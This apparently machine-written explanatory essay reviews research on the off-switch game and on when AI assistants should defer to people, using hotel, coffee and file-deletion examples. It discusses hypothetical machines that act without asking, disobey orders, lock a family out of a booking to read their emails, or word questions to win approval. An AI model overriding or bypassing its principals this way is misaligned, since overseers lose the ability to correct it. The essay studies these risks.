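*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to work out when a machine will let a person switch it off. The machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or tell the person about the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the machine off. The plan is worth U to the person, who knows U. The machine has only a probability for each possible value of U.

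Suppose the person is perfectly rational. She approves the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting at once always yields U, and switching off always yields 0. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative for every possible value of U, and so it is at least as good on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the machine's beliefs. If the machine thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The machine then has a reason to keep its off switch working, although nobody has programmed it to obey. The person's decision is valuable in the same way as the weather forecast in the umbrella example, because it carries information that the machine lacks.

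For instance, a digital assistant could move a family's holiday to a cheaper hotel. It estimates an 80% chance that the change would please them, which is worth +10, and a 20% chance that they chose the original hotel for a reason it has no record of, which would make the change worth −20. Changing the booking without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfectly rational parent would approve the change in the first case and stop it in the second, so asking first has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

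The argument holds only if the parent's answer depends on the hotel. If a random power cut switched the assistant off half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the assistant would do better to protect itself against power cuts.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Now suppose the parent makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

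This is more than 4 as long as e is less than one third.

| What the assistant does | If the change is good (80%) | If the change is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks someone who never errs | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Asks someone who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Asks someone who errs 40% of the time | 6 | −8 | 3.2 |

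*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad plans. If a parent approves every good change but also lets through a fraction f of the bad ones, asking is worth 8 − 4f. Even when f is 1, asking is worth 4, the same as acting at once. If a nervous parent stops every bad change but also blocks a fraction g of the good ones, asking is worth 8 − 8g, which falls below 4 when g passes one half. By this calculation, a machine has more reason to bypass a person who often says no than one who approves everything, which is worrying for any design that relies on people to stop bad changes.

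The limit also depends on the machine's confidence. If the assistant were 98% sure that the family would be pleased, acting at once would be worth 9.4 and asking would be worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it would ask only a person who erred less than about 4% of the time. If it were completely certain, any chance of error would make asking worse than acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a noisy-rational person, who errs less often when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about U follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is

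σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

π′(U) is how quickly the person's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first can make up for that loss if the machine is uncertain enough and the person's choices follow the plan's value closely enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would have little to do with how well it was driving, so the car should not offer the button.

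A machine needs some idea of what people want to propose a useful plan, so making it very uncertain to ensure that it always defers would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and adding more uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options.

The result also requires that asking cause little or no inconvenience. If the interruption were worth −5 to the family, asking even a perfect decision-maker would be worth only 3. The person must also be the machine's only source of information. An assistant that could read the family's old emails might lock them out of the booking, find out why they chose the hotel, and then decide for itself. If the emails made the right choice clear, this would be worth 8, which is better than asking anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and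 colleagues recognise this problem, and it seems to me the most serious one for highly capable machines, which will have many ways to get information.

### Obedience over many orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that gets a long series of orders from one person and can learn from them. Suppose a woman wants coffee every morning but absent-mindedly orders tea on two mornings in ten. An obedient robot serves the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that infers her taste and treats the tea orders as mistakes will eventually serve the right drink every time.

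Milli and colleagues proved that, if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot obeys every order only when the person is perfectly rational. When the person makes mistakes, the robot can serve them better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger this advantage over an obedient robot can eventually become, but the robot also learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants.

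But suppose the woman orders tea when her stomach is upset, and the robot knows nothing about stomachs. Her orders look the same as before, but now the obedient robot serves the right drink every time and the clever one is wrong on two mornings in ten. Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. Robots whose models left out some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the robots that simply followed orders, so it is safer to include too many features in a robot's model than too few.

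A robot can sometimes detect that it is missing something. Suppose a traveller can choose between three flights:

- $100 and two hours
- $200 and four hours
- $300 and six hours

Suppose a woman choosing among three flights orders a robot to book the second. If no weighting of price against time makes that flight the best of the three, a robot whose model includes only price and time will conclude that she made a mistake. But the flight may be the only one with wheelchair assistance. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain each order on its own. If the model often failed, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than one that always trusted its model when the model was missing features, and equally well when nothing was missing.

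"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience for now. The simulated people in the paper made only random errors. Someone with a systematic bias gives orders that look consistent, so checking orders for consistency would probably not reveal whether the person was biased or had a good reason for them.

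### When each knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a machine may have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In their example, someone wants to delete some files with a machine's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on only one of these versions, and only the machine has the information about which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

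| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the woman does best to say yes only if her computer runs version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. She and the machine do better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The machine doesn't ask about the old code because she would refuse to run it on version 1.0, where it would have worked.

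Garber and colleagues prove that making a person better informed can mean the machine should defer to her less. In a variation on their example, the woman doesn't know her version either. The best average they can reach is 0.5, which they can get if the machine asks every time and she approves every time. Once she learns her version, the best average rises to 1.75, but to reach it the machine has to stop asking about the old code. Its earlier questions about that code had no value, because she approved everything.

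In this example, the pair could avoid the problem if the machine told her which version the code was for. She could then make every decision, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. They also prove that more communication never lowers the best average result, but that a limited amount can make the machine defer less. In practice, communication will often be limited, because a capable machine may know far more than it can explain in the time someone has.

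### An assistance game with real people

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, using a version of the building game Minecraft. A person starts building a house from a blueprint. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so it has to infer what to build from the person's actions. Both score +1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one.

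A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which worked, extends the method behind AlphaZero. Its neural network predicts the hidden blueprint and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to plan.

The assistant needed simulated people to practise with, but perfectly rational ones behaved too differently from real people. A model trained only to earn reward finished 79% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. A model that imitated recordings of five people finished only 9%, because its small errors built up. Laidlaw and colleagues got the closest match, 26%, by combining imitation with planning.

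With this simulated builder, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved only about four actions. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to correction. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

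This is good evidence that a machine can learn to help someone whose goal it doesn't know, but weaker evidence about irrational people, because everyone in the study had a blueprint showing exactly what to build. Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with imitators, since standard training on human ratings was hard to apply to the game.

They suggest training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a hidden task, and the model would be rewarded only if a separate judge who knew the task found that it had been completed. This would encourage the model to ask questions and reduce its incentive to flatter. But the simulated users would have to make realistic mistakes, and the language models that Liu and colleagues tested predicted that people would be more rational than they are.

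### Following mistakes and overruling people

A machine that defers too much can do harm slowly, even if no single request looks like a mistake. Russell describes a future in which people let machines run their civilisation and gradually lose the ability to run it themselves. The machines might recognise this and offer to stand back, but he worries that people, because effort is tiring, would design machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them.

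Wängberg and colleagues point out that even a robot whose only purpose is to help a person will refuse to let them decide if it believes they are too irrational. In the hotel example, suppose the parent errs 10% of the time but the assistant believes the figure is 40%. It will estimate that asking is worth 3.2 and go ahead, which is worth 4, although asking is really worth 6.8. If it instead wrongly trusts someone who errs 40% of the time, it gets 3.2 when it could have had 4. As long as the person is right more than half the time, misplaced trust loses at most 2 points in this example, while misplaced distrust can lose up to 4. With other numbers, misplaced trust could lose more than misplaced distrust.

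An assistant's distrust of a person is also hard to correct from outside. Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that the family would like the new hotel and believes that the parent errs 40% of the time. If the parent says no, the assistant's confidence falls only to 97%. It can dismiss almost any protest as another error, even though its estimate of the parent's error rate may have come from a bad model.

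The off-switch game leaves out most of what a sensible human helper would do, such as asking again. If someone makes random slips 35% of the time, asking once is worth 3.8, a little less than acting at once. Asking three times and following the majority reduces the error rate to about 28% and raises the value to 4.6, if the slips are independent and the person doesn't mind being asked. Asking again doesn't correct a systematic bias, but showing people the relevant facts sometimes does. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles, seeing the totals was enough to correct the error, so a machine could display such totals and leave the decision to the person.

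People may also want to decide for themselves, even if they decide less well. If the parent puts a value of 2 on making the family's holiday choices, asking is worth 10 − 12e, and the assistant should ask anyone who errs less than half the time. Russell's framework allows a machine to count this preference, but the machine would have to learn that the preference exists, and it might never do so if it looked only at how holidays turned out.

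### People who have not made up their minds

All these calculations assume that the family has a preference about the hotel for the machine to discover. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often have no settled preference. According to the paper, people construct many of their preferences when they need them, from reasons and values such as fairness, beauty or loyalty, and these values don't always rank the options.

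One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, the offer of a slightly better apartment abroad would be enough to make the person prefer moving, and for many people it wouldn't be. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A machine that relied on one might steer the person towards a country before they had formed a view.

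The case for deference is also weaker when the person hasn't decided, because their answer may depend on how the machine asks, as people's answers did in the disease problem. A machine could therefore get approval through its choice of wording while appearing to defer.

Tan and colleagues conclude that rationality doesn't require people to have a complete ranking of their options, and many decision theorists agree. Expected utility theory might seem to require one, and the usual argument is that anyone with a gap in their ranking can lose out through a series of trades. Suppose a woman can't rank a job in nursing against a career in music. She swaps the nursing job for the music career, then swaps that for a nursing job with lower pay, which she also can't rank against music. She now has something plainly worse than what she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she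 can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

They also object that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences deserve respect. People adapt to what is available, so someone who has lived under oppression may ask for very little. A machine that perfectly satisfied that preference would help keep the person deprived.

### Different people, and the same person later

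Russell has answered a related criticism, that there is no single set of human values to put into a machine. In *Human-Compatible AI* (Gardels), he replies that nobody he knows in the field thinks there is one, and that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants people to avoid. By preferences he means whatever people would like, from the right pizza to the survival of humanity. A machine could in principle learn a separate model of each person's preferences, for everyone on Earth. It would then follow a group's preferences when an action affected only that group, and would have to make trade-offs when groups disagreed, as governments and companies do. He also sets limits, saying that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious belief that requires killing that person.

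This handles disagreement between people well, provided that someone can compare one person's gains with another's, which Russell lists among the open problems. It doesn't help with the would-be emigrant, whose own values conflict. A more detailed model of that person would describe the conflict more accurately but wouldn't resolve it.

Russell treats changing preferences as an open problem too. A machine that helps someone for years has to decide whether to serve the person they are now, the person they will become, or some average. It might also gradually change their preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as propaganda does. Tan and colleagues accept a partial solution for changes that come from learning. If someone would give up a plan after hearing the facts, the machine can aim for what they would want if they knew those facts. This solution doesn't help when someone's values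 change for other reasons, such as becoming a parent or joining a religion, because neither the earlier nor the later person is better informed.

### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues don't want to abandon preferences altogether. They think a machine can reasonably learn a single scale of better and worse for limited tasks where people are usually willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip, or building a house from a blueprint in Minecraft.

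For machines with wider responsibilities, Tan and colleagues propose two changes. One is to leave gaps in the machine's preferences. A machine could prefer doing a task well to doing it badly, but have no preference about which task it is given or whether it is switched off. It would then have no reason to manipulate people into giving it easier work. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, it wouldn't need to believe that the person with the switch decides well. The researchers admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into a large system.

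They would also change the target, so that developers align a machine with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and they want the people affected to negotiate those standards. Medicine shows how this differs from counting errors. In many countries, a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without asking, but must accept a competent adult's refusal even when sure it is a mistake. The doctor doesn't estimate whether the patient errs more than a third of the time. The rule makes some allowance for irrationality, because someone has to judge whether the patient is competent, but an unwise choice alone doesn't take the decision away from the patient.

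Tan and colleagues present this as a research programme, not a finished argument. It works best where people have long argued about a role, as courts and doctors have about consent. But a general-purpose assistant may be someone's tutor, accountant and confidant in a single afternoon, and people haven't agreed on when each of these should overrule the person they're helping.
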